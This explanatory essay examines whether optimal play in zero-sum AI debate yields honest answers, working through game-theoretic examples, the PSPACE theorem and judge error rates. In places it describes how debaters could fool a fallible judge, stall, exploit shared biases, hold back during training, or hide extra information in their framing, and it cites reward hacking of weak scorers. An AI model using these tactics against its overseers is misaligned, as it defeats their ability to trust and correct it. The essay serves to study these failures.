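# Does optimal play in a zero-sum AI debate lead to honesty?

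## What is the debate game, and what was claimed for it in 2018?

Debate is a method for training AI systems to answer questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems, the debaters, each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, and one debater's win is the other's loss. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hypothesized that debaters who play this game optimally will produce honest information "far beyond the capabilities of the human judge".

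### Rewarding answers that people cannot check

Developers shape much of a model's behaviour by reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, a person or another model scores it, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The resulting behaviour therefore depends on the scores. People can demonstrate some tasks for the model. Other tasks are hard to demonstrate but easy to judge. For example, few people could control a robot's joints to make it do a backflip, but anyone can see whether it succeeded. On still harder tasks, an answer can look right but contain a flaw too subtle for the scorer to notice. Irving and colleagues designed debate for these tasks.

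In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems, and withdrew three of them for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 14 more proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal for frontier mathematics. They also found that 42% of the results came with a complete certificate in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. For the rest, somebody has to read the argument to find any mistakes. The same is true of answers to questions like "Should we interview Eve?", an example from the 2018 paper, because they will never come with a certificate.

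Bad scores do more damage than letting the odd mistake through. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe what happens when the scorer is weaker than the model it scores: training finds the scorer's systematic errors and exploits them, so that approval goes up while accuracy goes down. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a second model does the scoring.)

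An obvious remedy is to train another system to point out flaws in the answer, but the alleged flaws may be bogus, so the scorer may need help judging them too. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving recalled imagining a module to explain the answers, then another to explain the explanations, and finding the idea ridiculous. The Go program AlphaGo changed Irving's mind. If each module must find flaws in the previous one's output, the endless series becomes a game between two players with opposed interests, and machine learning had just become very good at such games.

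### The rules

The 2018 game has five rules.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge sees the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

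The judge also needs instructions in ordinary language. The paper suggests "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

Rule 2 separates this game from a courtroom or a school debating contest, where somebody hands each side its position. Here each debater chooses what to defend, so nobody has to argue for a falsehood, and if both believe the same answer both can give it. They then compete over who supports it better. (The paper's own small experiment, on images of handwritten digits, did assign one debater to lie, as a way of testing whether lying could win.)

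After training, a user can skip the debate and simply take the debater's opening answer. No opponent challenges that answer, so the user relies on what the debater learned from facing one in training. In the interview, Irving also described more careful ways to use the system, such as having the model play out a thousand debates internally before answering, or having the user judge a few debates.

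### Alaska or Bali

The paper's worked example is the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice, the first debater, says Alaska. Someone who hears only her answer can't tell whether there is a better destination. Bob, the second debater, says Bali. If the judge can reliably rank any two destinations, the debate could end here, because Bob can beat any answer except the best by naming a better one. Alice can therefore win only by opening with the best destination.

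Alice replies that although Bali seems warmer, the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater can think of nothing more to say that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. It should not stop just because the judge feels certain. After two moves the judge may have thought Bali was obviously right, having forgotten about passports, and after three may have thought the same of Alaska, not knowing about the expedited service.

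Suppose that Alice, instead of raising the passport, had said "Wait, no...Hawaii!" Bob should win, even if Hawaii really is the best of the three. He offered Bali as a reason to reject Alaska, and switching to Hawaii doesn't answer that objection. Irving and colleagues admit that this would be an odd way to treat people, who change their minds in good discussions. But the rule makes sense if the user is going to take the opening answer, because a debater who could replace it with a better one halfway through would have much less reason to start with a good one.

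It also keeps debates short. The full case for a destination includes the beaches, the weather in February, the price of flights and every reply to every point about them. The debaters follow just one line of argument, each choosing the statement that most damages the other side's case.

### Optimal play in a very small debate

Game theory has exact terms for playing well, which a two-move debate can illustrate. In this example, Alice opens with either the true answer or a false one, and Bob replies once with either a general complaint or a specific objection. The judge sometimes errs, so each pair of moves gives Alice some probability of winning. These probabilities are invented.

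| Alice opens with | Bob replies with | Alice wins | Bob wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| the true answer | a general complaint | 70% | 30% |
| the true answer | a specific objection | 60% | 40% |
| a false answer | a general complaint | 90% | 10% |
| a false answer | a specific objection | 20% | 80% |

*Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) defines a game as zero-sum if the players' payoffs always add up to zero. Debate is such a game if a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. The winning chances in the table add up to 100% instead, but this doesn't change the equilibria, as Kenton and colleagues note when they give one debater a payoff of *r* and the other 1 − *r*.

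Optimal play means choosing each move to get the best result against the strongest possible replies. We can find it by working backwards from the last move. After either opening, Bob's best reply is the specific objection, which leaves Alice with 60% after the true answer and 20% after the false one. Foreseeing this, Alice opens with the true answer. The 60% is Alice's minimax value, the result Alice can guarantee whatever Bob does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that because my opponent's gain is my loss, I should choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

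A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A strategy here is a complete plan, including replies to moves the other player never makes. In one equilibrium of this game, Alice opens with the true answer and Bob plans to make the specific objection to whichever answer she gives. Alice would drop from 60% to 20% if she lied, and Bob would drop from 40% to 30% if he complained vaguely about the true answer. The equilibrium also depends on Bob's planned objection to the false answer, even though Alice never gives that answer. If he planned only a vague complaint against it, Alice would do better to lie.

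That lie would be a best response, meaning the strategy that does best against a particular opponent, who may be imperfect. If Bob only complains in general terms, the false answer wins 90% of the time and the true one 70%. So the best response to a weak opponent can be the opposite of optimal play in the same game.

The table has other equilibria too, because Bob could fumble his reply to the false answer as often as four times in seven before lying became worthwhile for Alice. In all of them Alice opens with the truth and wins 60% of the time. Her win rate stays the same because a player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, use this fact to divide a full debate into an answering phase and an argumentation phase. Once both debaters have answered, the argument has a fixed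 value under optimal play, so they can choose their answers as if from a table listing the value of each pair. Kovařík and Carey then turn what Irving and colleagues had hoped for into a general problem, which is to identify the questions for which every optimal strategy gives only true answers.

The definitions don't settle whether optimal play is honest. Honesty was optimal in the small example only because of the probabilities used. If the specific objection had left the false answer with a 65% chance of winning instead of 20%, the optimal play would have been to lie.

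### The claim and the hopes

Irving and colleagues' argument depends on what they call the central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question. They offer some support for it, including a theorem from complexity theory about idealised judges who never err, and an analogy with Go, where a novice can count the final score of a game between masters. They then list what one can hope for if the claim is true.

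They hope that in all Nash equilibria both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, hunting for details and counterarguments that the other has missed. The word "all" does some work here. Equilibria of a zero-sum game agree on payoffs, but they need not agree on behaviour, and an honest equilibrium would be small comfort if training could just as well settle into a dishonest one. (The paper speaks of Nash equilibria instead of optimal play partly because it also considers versions in which the debaters move simultaneously.)

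They also hope that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which neural networks learn, can find approximate equilibria through self-play, in which a model plays against copies of itself. Training would also have to remain stable after reaching an equilibrium, and the paper describes how it might not. The debaters become honest, forget how to answer lies because nobody tells any, and then lose to the first debater that lies again. In the small table, this would mean that Bob forgets his objection because he never has to use it.

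The remaining hope is that debaters at equilibrium are about as strong as AI trained with no safety measures. If debate made models weaker, developers would be less likely to use it.

The paper itself uses the words "hypothesis" and "hope", and it openly acknowledges gaps in the argument. Real debaters will never play perfectly, so the method needs nearly optimal play to be honest as well, and the paper describes its hope for this as "far from a solid argument". Irving and his co-authors also knew of no theory explaining why self-play should settle stably on optimal play. OpenAI's public announcement of the work, *AI safety via debate* (2018), warned that debate might reach neither optimal play nor correct statements, and that people might be poor judges. In an interview a year later, Irving said that a debater that plays well would be aligned if telling the truth were the best way to play,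 but he called these "large assumptions".

The 2018 claim is also somewhat vague about whether debaters are supposed to be correct, truthful or honest. An answer is correct if it is true. A debater is truthful if every statement it makes is true, and honest if it asserts only what it believes and does not try to mislead. A debater might open with the correct answer but defend it with an invented statistic because the judge likes statistics. The rules reward whatever wins the judge's verdict, so showing that the opening answer is true is not enough to show that the debater is honest.

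### The argument as a list of premises

The case for trusting a model trained this way needs at least the following steps.

1. **The judge can be brought to reject any false answer.** For each false answer there is a refutation, meaning a reply or line of replies after which the judge rules against it whatever its defender says.
2. **So the best opening is a true answer.** This follows from the first premise only if a true answer can survive attack. If clever objections sink true answers as well, truth has no advantage.
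3. **Zero-sum rewards prevent collusion.** A debater that exposes its opponent's lie takes the win. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, and saw a problem: with no prior definition of honesty to score against, the two could agree on lies that sound consistent and both collect the reward.
4. **Self-play comes close to optimal play.** Training has to produce debaters that find the strong replies, including the refutations that would make lying unprofitable.
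5. **Near-optimal play is still honest.** The debaters will make mistakes. The hope is that these are overlooked arguments, with no attempt to deceive.
6. **The trained model keeps behaving this way.** It must go on answering as it did in training, on new questions, and in the cheapest form of use with no opponent waiting to reply.

The first two concern the judge and the question, and would be true or false even if nobody ever trained a debater. The last three concern what training produces. Honesty could be the optimal strategy in debate even if every debater anyone manages to train is dishonest.

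Irving later helped to write a stricter version, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025). It sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on a debate-trained research agent inside an AI company. Training must have reached an approximate equilibrium of the game; in any such equilibrium, the agent must err in no more than a small fraction of cases; the error rate must stay low in use; and the agent must work in a setting where that many errors cannot cause a disaster. The paper defines honesty as giving correct answers, which avoids the harder question of what the agent believes. Rather than assume the sixth premise, it has the debates and training continue for as long as the agent is in use. It also adds conditions missing from the 2018 list, including evidence that the model did not hold back during training by avoiding moves that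 would have won. Nobody yet knows how to obtain that evidence reliably, and Buhl and colleagues do not think their sketch can currently support a strong argument that a system is safe.

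## Why would the best opening answer be the true one?

If every false answer has a refutation and the true answer has none, a debater who plays optimally will open with the true answer.

### Working back from the verdict

An office wants to know which of two printers will cost less over three years. Printer A costs £100 to buy and £5 a month in ink, for a total of £280. Printer B costs £200 to buy and £2 a month in ink, for a total of £272. The true answer is therefore B, although A looks cheaper in the shop. The debaters have worked this out, and the judge, who hasn't, can check any price that a debater quotes.

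Alice chooses a printer to defend, and Bob defends the other one. To keep the example small, printer B's defender always speaks first, printer A's defender replies once, and each has only two statements to choose from.

| B's defender says | A's defender replies | The judge rules for |
|---|---|---|
| B saves £108 on ink over three years | A costs £100 less to buy | B |
| B saves £108 on ink over three years | ink prices may change | B |
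| B is better made | A costs £100 less to buy | A |
| B is better made | ink prices may change | B |

As before, we start with the last move. A's defender loses with either reply to the ink argument, but can win against the remark about build quality by mentioning the purchase price. B's defender can foresee this, and so argues from the ink. Whoever defends B therefore wins, so Alice should open with B.

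Backward induction, a method from game theory, works for a debate of any fixed length. It assigns each possible complete debate a 1 if the judge rules for Alice and a 0 if the judge rules for Bob, then works back towards the start. On Alice's turn, a position is worth the highest value she can move to, and on Bob's turn, it is worth the lowest value he can move to. Every position therefore gets a 1 or a 0, including the one just after Alice's opening.

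Let *V*(*a*) be the value of the game to Alice after she opens with answer *a*. This value is 0 if Bob has a refutation of *a*, and 1 if Alice has a winning response to everything he might try. Every opening has one of these two values because the debate ends after a fixed number of moves and both debaters see every statement.

By assumption, each false answer has a refutation, so *V* = 0 for all of them. The true answer has none, so *V* = 1. Alice wants the highest value, so she opens with the true answer. If the question has several true answers, they all score 1 and she can give any of them.

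If Alice has no true answer, every opening loses, and optimal play gives her no reason to prefer one falsehood to another. To avoid this, Irving and colleagues propose that the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. Suppose the question is who will win a board game, and the debate can last at most 100 moves. Alice answers that the game will last too long for the debate to settle who wins. They then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within the limit, he has refuted her claim of ignorance. The judge has to get the balance right, though, since debate would be useless if pleading ignorance always won.

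### When both debaters answer at once

Now suppose that both debaters choose their answers at the same time, that the true answer beats any false one in the argument that follows, and that each debater wins half the time if they give the same answer. Alice's chances of winning are then as follows.

| | Bob gives the true answer | Bob gives a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice gives the true answer** | 50% | 100% |
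| **Alice gives the same false answer as Bob would** | 0% | 50% |

Two truthful debaters each win half the time. If Alice switches to the lie, her chance of winning falls from 50% to 0%, so neither debater has a reason to switch. If both tell the lie, they also each win half the time, but either could go from 50% to 100% by switching to the truth.

Lying occasionally doesn't help either. The game treats the two debaters alike, so an optimal strategy must have at least a 50% chance of winning against every opponent. A debater who lies one time in ten has only a 45% chance against a truthful one. Under these assumptions, the opening answers are true in every equilibrium, as Irving and colleagues hoped. Speaking last can be an advantage, so Kovařík and Carey keep the treatment equal by choosing at random who argues first.

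In a 2018 online discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues, the computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out that if honesty is the better strategy, both debaters will most likely argue for the same answer. It is unclear what such a debate would look like, or what it would mean to say that a debater who switches arguments loses.

Irving replied that once both debaters have given the same true answer, the structure of the rest of the game "doesn't matter". He thought the important questions were what happens close to that point, and whether the debaters would be drawn to ties, so that both would want to give the same answer even when it was slightly wrong.

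The first part of the reply is right that the user gets a true answer whoever wins. But the judge still has to pick a winner, and the debaters still compete to be picked. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can still choose which true claims to make, how to frame them and what order to put them in. In their formal model, a debater reports a long series of probabilities and can shift each one slightly without hurting its chances of winning. These shifts can carry information unrelated to the question, and the amount of this information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

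Irving's worry about slightly wrong answers depends on how well the judge can distinguish them from the exact truth. If both debaters are slightly wrong, either can win outright by switching to the exact truth, provided the judge can tell the difference. Otherwise, switching gains nothing.

Kovařík and Carey's model has a version of this problem. Their judge ends with a numerical estimate, and each debater does better the closer its answer is to that estimate. Suppose the estimate is 0.4 when the debater arguing for a high number goes first, and 0.6 when that debater goes second. Then every answer from 0.4 to 0.6 is optimal, whatever the true answer is. The debaters could settle on a wrong answer that neither would gain by correcting.

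### The PSPACE theorem

So far we have assumed that the refutations exist. Irving and colleagues also prove a theorem that guarantees they do for a very large class of questions.

They replace the human judge with a computer program, *H*, which reads the question and the debate and gives a verdict in polynomial time. The number of steps therefore grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists use polynomial time as a rough standard for what is practical to compute. The debaters can compute anything.

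How hard a question the judge can settle depends on how many moves the debaters get.

| Moves | A "yes" answer means that | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| none | *H* accepts the question | P |
| 1 | there is an *x* that *H* accepts | NP |
| 2 | there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H* accepts the pair | second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| *n* | there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, there is a *z*..., with *n* choices in all | *n*th level of the polynomial hierarchy |
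| polynomially many | the same pattern, with more choices for longer questions | PSPACE |

P contains the problems the judge can solve alone, and NP contains those where the judge can check a solution someone else has found. For example, seating 200 wedding guests at a round table with no enemies side by side may be very hard, but checking a finished seating plan is easy.

Two moves are enough for the holiday question, where Bob only has to name a better destination if there is one. Each extra move takes the judge one level further up the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

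Irving and colleagues compare these levels with ways of training AI. Supervised learning, where people supply the answers, corresponds to P. Reinforcement learning corresponds to NP, and debate corresponds to the levels above NP.

The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, in a debate of polynomially many moves, gives the right answer. The proof starts from a textbook result. For every PSPACE problem there is a polynomial-time program *H* such that the answer to a question *q* is "yes" exactly when

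∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ ∀*x*₃ ... *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, ...) = 1.

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". In the debate, *H* is the judge, Alice argues for "yes" and makes the ∃ choices, and Bob argues for "no" and makes the ∀ choices. If the formula is true, Alice has a first move that leaves her another good move whatever Bob replies, and so on until *H* rules for her. If the formula is false, Bob always has a reply that keeps it false, and he wins. So the side with the right answer has a winning strategy, and a debater who can choose a side should choose that one.

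The textbook result depends on a method that is a kind of debate. A computer with limited memory can run for an enormous number of steps, but the contents of its memory at any moment are short enough to write down. Suppose Alice claims that a computation reaches "yes" after 1,024 steps. She states what the memory contains at step 512, and Bob says which half he disputes. Alice then states what the memory contains at the midpoint of that half, and they continue in the same way. After ten exchanges, the dispute is about a single step, which the judge can check. Doubling the length of the computation adds one exchange.

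Debates of this kind can't settle problems outside PSPACE. A computer can find the optimal moves by exploring the tree one line at a time, reusing the same memory for each, so it can solve by itself any problem that such a debate can settle.

Most computer scientists expect PSPACE to be far larger than P, in which case the debaters greatly extend what the judge can settle. But nobody has proved that the two classes differ. If they are equal, the judge could in principle settle the same questions without the debaters. Lance Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that even the narrower question of P versus NP is still far out of reach, and that nobody knows whether computers can count the solutions to an NP problem in polynomial time.

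### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the problem of counting the prime numbers up to some large number. The method is the same for small numbers. There are six primes from 1 to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are seven.

| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | True count | How Alice divides her claim | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8 and 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
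| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12 and 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14 and 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime and 16 is not | 15 |

The judge checks 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and rules for Bob. Alice could have put her extra prime somewhere else, but a false total always leaves at least one false half for Bob to dispute, because correct counts for both halves would have added up to the correct total.

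If Alice had said six, she could have given the true count at every stage. Whatever Bob disputed, the debate would have ended at a single number that she had described correctly.

The judge did four small additions and tested one number. To count the primes up to 10⁶⁰, the debaters would need about 200 halvings, and the judge would again test only one number at the end. Direct calculation is infeasible at this size. The method in *Computing π(N)* (Hirsch, Kessler and Mendlovic, 2022) takes roughly the square root of *N* steps, which here is 10³⁰. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would take more than 30,000 years.

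But to play well, Alice has to know the total and the count for each half, and Bob has to know which of her counts is false. Debate makes the judge's job easy, but the debaters still have to do the whole calculation, which is why the theorem assumes they have unlimited computing power.

### How one line can stand for the whole tree

In the small debate, the judge looked at one number out of sixteen. This was enough because Bob chose it, and he knew where the false count was and wanted to win. If Bob plays optimally and still loses, no other challenge would have worked, and the judge can accept Alice's answer without seeing the rest of the tree.

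The inference depends on how well Bob plays. If he disputed a random half each time, he would reach the false claim about 15 only one time in sixteen, and otherwise Alice's lie would survive. When it did, the judge would see the same sort of debate as if Alice had told the truth, with a few correct sums and a correct claim about a single number at the end.

With strong debaters, the judge needs to read remarkably little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, describe a debate in which Alice writes out the result of every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob picked, Alice's result for it and the two inputs it depends on. For a computation of about a million steps (2²⁰), this comes to 20 bits for Bob's choice and 3 for Alice's values. They prove that the problems that debate can decide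 efficiently are exactly those that a judge can settle by reading a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the question's length. (Strictly, this is a slightly larger class than PSPACE, because the judge can also have some fixed help for each length of question.)

This reasoning requires the judge to accept that one flaw is enough to defeat an argument. In competitive debating, by contrast, a team loses marks for leaving an argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues suspect that human judges may find the one-flaw rule unnatural. If Bob makes a moving point and a weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading, the judge may still be inclined to believe Bob because of the moving one.

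### Where a single line is not enough

Some conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence, and discrediting one piece does not discredit the rest. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak one only if the stated confidence is too high.

Wei Dai objected that an honest Alice with limited time will overestimate some points and underestimate others. Bob can put all his effort into half of them and attack the one where she was most overconfident. This would disadvantage any answer that needs several weak arguments, even if Alice had weighed them as well as anyone could.

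Alternatively, one debater could summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the parts combine by something as simple as addition, as they do with the primes. Irving and colleagues don't know whether it works in general.

Random events cause a different problem. Suppose Alice claims that a typical run of 100 coin tosses is 100 heads. Bob disputes half of the run, then half of that, until they reach a single toss that came up heads, which is plausible on its own. A run of 100 heads has a probability of about one in 10³⁰, but no single toss shows that Alice's claim is false. The same could happen in a debate over a simulation of the economy or the weather if Alice picks the random events one by one to reach the outcome she wants. Bob may be able to point to some overall measure that looks implausible, but Irving and colleagues doubt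 that one always exists, and they leave the problem open.

A debate can also be too short, or its language too limited, for the true answer to be the best opening. In Kovařík and Carey's model, debaters can only reveal individual facts. A debate might be about whether ten switches are all on, where each is equally likely to be on or off. All ten are on, but each debater can reveal only three switches. The honest debater reveals three that are on, and the other reveals only irrelevant facts. Seven switches are still hidden, so the judge puts the chance that all ten are on at 1 in 128. Since the debaters do best by matching the judge's estimate, the optimal answer is "almost certainly not".

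The result is just as bad if the question is whether an even number of switches is on. Even if the debaters reveal six switches between them, the judge still puts the probability at 50%, because any hidden switch could change the answer. The only optimal answer is "50%", which is wrong.

Both failures go away if the debaters can make claims about groups of switches. Alice says that all ten are on, and Bob has to name one that is off. For the other question, she can say whether the number is even or odd in each half, and Bob can pursue the error as he did with the primes. Kovařík and Carey expect high-level claims like these to make debates shorter and to encourage consistency.

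They describe another problem, stalling, that seems harder to remove. A debater raises an alarming objection that has a good answer, but the answer takes several turns to explain. The opponent has to spend those turns on it, and the debate may end before the debaters get back to the question.

Short debates may also favour answers that are easy to defend. Dai gave the example of an AI that writes software. Good design takes a long time to explain, while speed and small size are easy to demonstrate, so the debaters might produce fast, small programs with poor designs. Irving replied that this could equally be called a bias towards answers that people can be confident of. He thought it mattered whether the bias leads to misleading answers or only to less precise ones.

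### From the theorem to a given judge

Irving and colleagues describe the theorem as an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. The theorem depends on two assumptions that no developer can simply adopt.

One assumption is that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, agree that if both debaters know how the judge decides and play optimally, the opening answer is always true. But a debater may not be able to find a winning strategy even if one exists. They also think an advanced AI's advantage over people will probably come more from facts it has learned about the world than from raw computation. Researchers have designed debates for debaters with less computing power, for instance in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) and *How to Have a Sensitive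 Debate* (2026).

The other assumption is that we can choose the judge to fit the problem. The proof takes the judge program *H* from the problem itself, which guarantees that the refutations exist. A developer who wants to know whether to interview Eve has no such program and must rely on the verdicts of people, or of models trained to imitate them. Backward induction still works with those verdicts, but it finds the answer that this particular judge cannot be argued out of, and whether that answer is true depends on the judge.

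A single wrong verdict can be enough to make a false answer the best opening. The printer example shows this if we change only the first line of the table. B's defender says that B saves £108 on ink, A's defender replies that A costs £100 less to buy, and the judge, swayed by the lower price, now rules for A.

| B's defender says | A's defender replies | The judge rules for |
|---|---|---|
| B saves £108 on ink over three years | A costs £100 less to buy | **A** (wrong) |
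| B saves £108 on ink over three years | ink prices may change | B |
| B is better made | A costs £100 less to buy | A |
| B is better made | ink prices may change | B |

A's defender can now win against either argument by mentioning the purchase price, and B's defender has no winning move left. So *V*(A) = 1 and *V*(B) = 0, the reverse of before. Alice should therefore open with A, although both debaters know that B is £8 cheaper. If they chose their answers at the same time, they would both say A. Apart from that opening answer, A's defender never has to say anything false, because A does cost £100 less to buy.

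A wrong verdict on the last line of the table would have changed nothing, because B's defender would still have chosen the ink argument and won. A judge can therefore be wrong about many possible debates without doing any harm, but optimal debaters will look for errors that help them win.

The judge's errors can also multiply the debaters' mistakes when the debaters have to learn how the judge decides. Lechner and colleagues construct problems in which the best learner makes only *d* mistakes if the judge is always right, but a number proportional to *d* × *k* if the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts.

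Irving and colleagues infer from the theorem that, above some level of judging ability, debate is limited practically only by the debaters' abilities. They leave the question of whether people reach that level to experiments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports better results for people than for weaker AI judges.

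## What does the argument need from the judge?

The judge needs to rule correctly at the points where optimal debaters would stop, but doesn't need to know the answer to the question being debated or be able to work it out.

Irving and colleagues give the example of a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that the proof is wrong and names the line with the first mistake. The debate narrows until both sides agree that a "free functor" is the left adjoint of a "forgetful functor", that there is only one forgetful functor, and that it has only one left adjoint. Alice still denies that there is only one free functor. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can see that she has contradicted herself. She can't switch to another line, because she began by saying where the first mistake was. Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy,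 since a debater might slip in a step that looks logical but has a flaw the opponent misses.

The judge must also be right at some points that the debate never reaches. Bob resigns because he foresees how the judge would rule if he continued, and Alice avoids a lie because she foresees the verdict on Bob's refutation. If they foresee that the judge would rule wrongly, they will play differently.

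The judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether this condition holds. Suppose Alice has given the true answer and four moves remain, starting with Bob's. If the debaters have ten options at each move, there are 10,000 possible debates. Alice can guarantee a win if she has one good reply to each of Bob's ten attacks and one to each of his ten follow-ups, and the judge rules correctly on the 100 debates that result. The judge could be wrong about the other 99% of debates. But Bob can guarantee a win even if the judge is right about 99% of debates, as long as the 100 wrong verdicts cover every reply Alice could make to one of his attacks and then to one follow-up in each case.

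### How an opponent uses a small error rate

Suppose that a true answer faces 100 possible objections, all unsound, and that the judge has an independent 1% chance of upholding each one. Suppose also that the judge's reactions are fixed, so a debater who knows the judge well can predict them. An objection picked at random has a 1% chance of succeeding. An optimal opponent picks one that will succeed, if there is one, and the chance that there is at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

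Now suppose that Alice has two sound rebuttals to each objection, and that an objection succeeds only if the judge would misjudge both. The chance of this is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The chance that at least one of the 100 objections succeeds is then 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%.

| Possible objections | Opponent wins if the judge must err once | Opponent wins if the judge must misjudge two rebuttals |
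|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 10% |

The judge's errors therefore do more harm when the attacker has more objections to choose from, and less when the defender has more replies.

Alice can look for the judge's errors too. Suppose she could open with any of 100 false answers, each with a single refutation that the judge has an independent 1% chance of rejecting. There is then a 63% chance that at least one of the false answers would win. Even if the true answer would also win, optimal play gives her no reason to prefer it.

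In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' debates, the judge checks only one of about a million steps, and there is no room for a second rebuttal. If Alice's computation is correct, Bob can still win by pointing to a correct step that the judge would mistake for an error. Even if the judge has only a one-in-a-million chance of misreading each step, there is about a 65% chance that such a step exists. A computer could check any step without error, but a person judging ordinary claims would need an error rate far below one in a million to make Bob unlikely to win this way.

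Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits shows both debaters searching in this way. The judge, a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from six random pixels of its ink, was right 59.4% of the time. An honest debater and a liar then took turns choosing the pixels instead, each using a search program that could consult the judge at every step. The liar had to name a false digit in advance, but won if any of the nine possible lies worked. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%, so the honest debater gained more from the search than the liar.

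Most of the remaining errors came from false claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, whereas with random pixels the judge had confused all sorts of digits. A 5 was especially easy to pass off as an 8. The debaters could reveal only ink, so the honest one could not show the blank space where an 8 would have had a stroke.

### Errors with a common cause

The 63% holds only if the opponent can predict the judge's errors. If each verdict instead has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the opponent can't tell which objection will work and wins only 1% of the time.

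Fixed errors are worse than random ones, especially when they share a cause. Suppose a judge upholds any objection that uses a certain impressive technical term. If one objection in 100 can use the term, the judge's error rate is still 1%, but every true answer faces an objection that works. The opponent also has to discover the trick only once, whereas if the errors were scattered, an objection that worked on one question wouldn't help on the next.

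Extra rebuttals also stop helping when the judge's errors have a common cause. The 1% figure came from multiplying two independent chances. If the same confusion makes the judge reject both rebuttals, the second adds nothing and the opponent's chance goes back to 63%. This matters for training because a model can learn a trick that works on many questions. Kenton and colleagues found that models do learn to exploit their judges.

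Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges. In the example with 100 objections and one rebuttal, three judges with independent errors would cut the opponent's chance from 63% to about 3%. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, warns that juries can make shared biases worse. If each judge is wrong 60% of the time on some kind of question, a majority vote of three judges is wrong 65% of the time, and a majority vote of seven is wrong 71% of the time. Optimal debaters would steer towards such questions.

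### An ideal judge who runs out of time

A judge can also fail without misjudging anything. In Kovařík and Carey's formal model, the source of the earlier examples with ten switches, the world consists of separate facts, and the question asks for a number between 0 and 1 that depends on them. The model makes these assumptions:

- Both debaters know every fact, and in each round each of them reveals one.
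- They never lie about a fact, because the judge can check one and penalise a lie.
- The judge knows in advance how likely every possible world is, and updates correctly on each fact revealed.
- The judge treats the facts as if they had turned up by chance, ignoring that the debaters chose them.
- The judge has patience for only a fixed number of rounds.

Debaters do best by matching the judge's final estimate, as in the earlier examples. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if every equilibrium leads to the true answer.

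If the answer depends on no more facts than there are rounds, the debate is truth-promoting, because either debater can reveal every relevant fact alone. With one more relevant fact, the error can be as large as possible in the worst case and one half on average.

When the facts are independent pieces of evidence, a debate has only one optimal answer, and the order of speaking makes no difference. But that answer can still be wrong if the debate is short. Suppose a claim starts at even odds. One fact multiplies the odds in its favour by eight, and six weaker facts each halve them. With all seven facts, the odds are one to eight, or a probability of 11%.

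| Rounds | Facts for the claim | Facts against it | Judge's final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the strong one | one weak one | 80% |
| 3 | the strong one | three weak ones | 50% |
| 6 | the strong one | all six weak ones | 11% |

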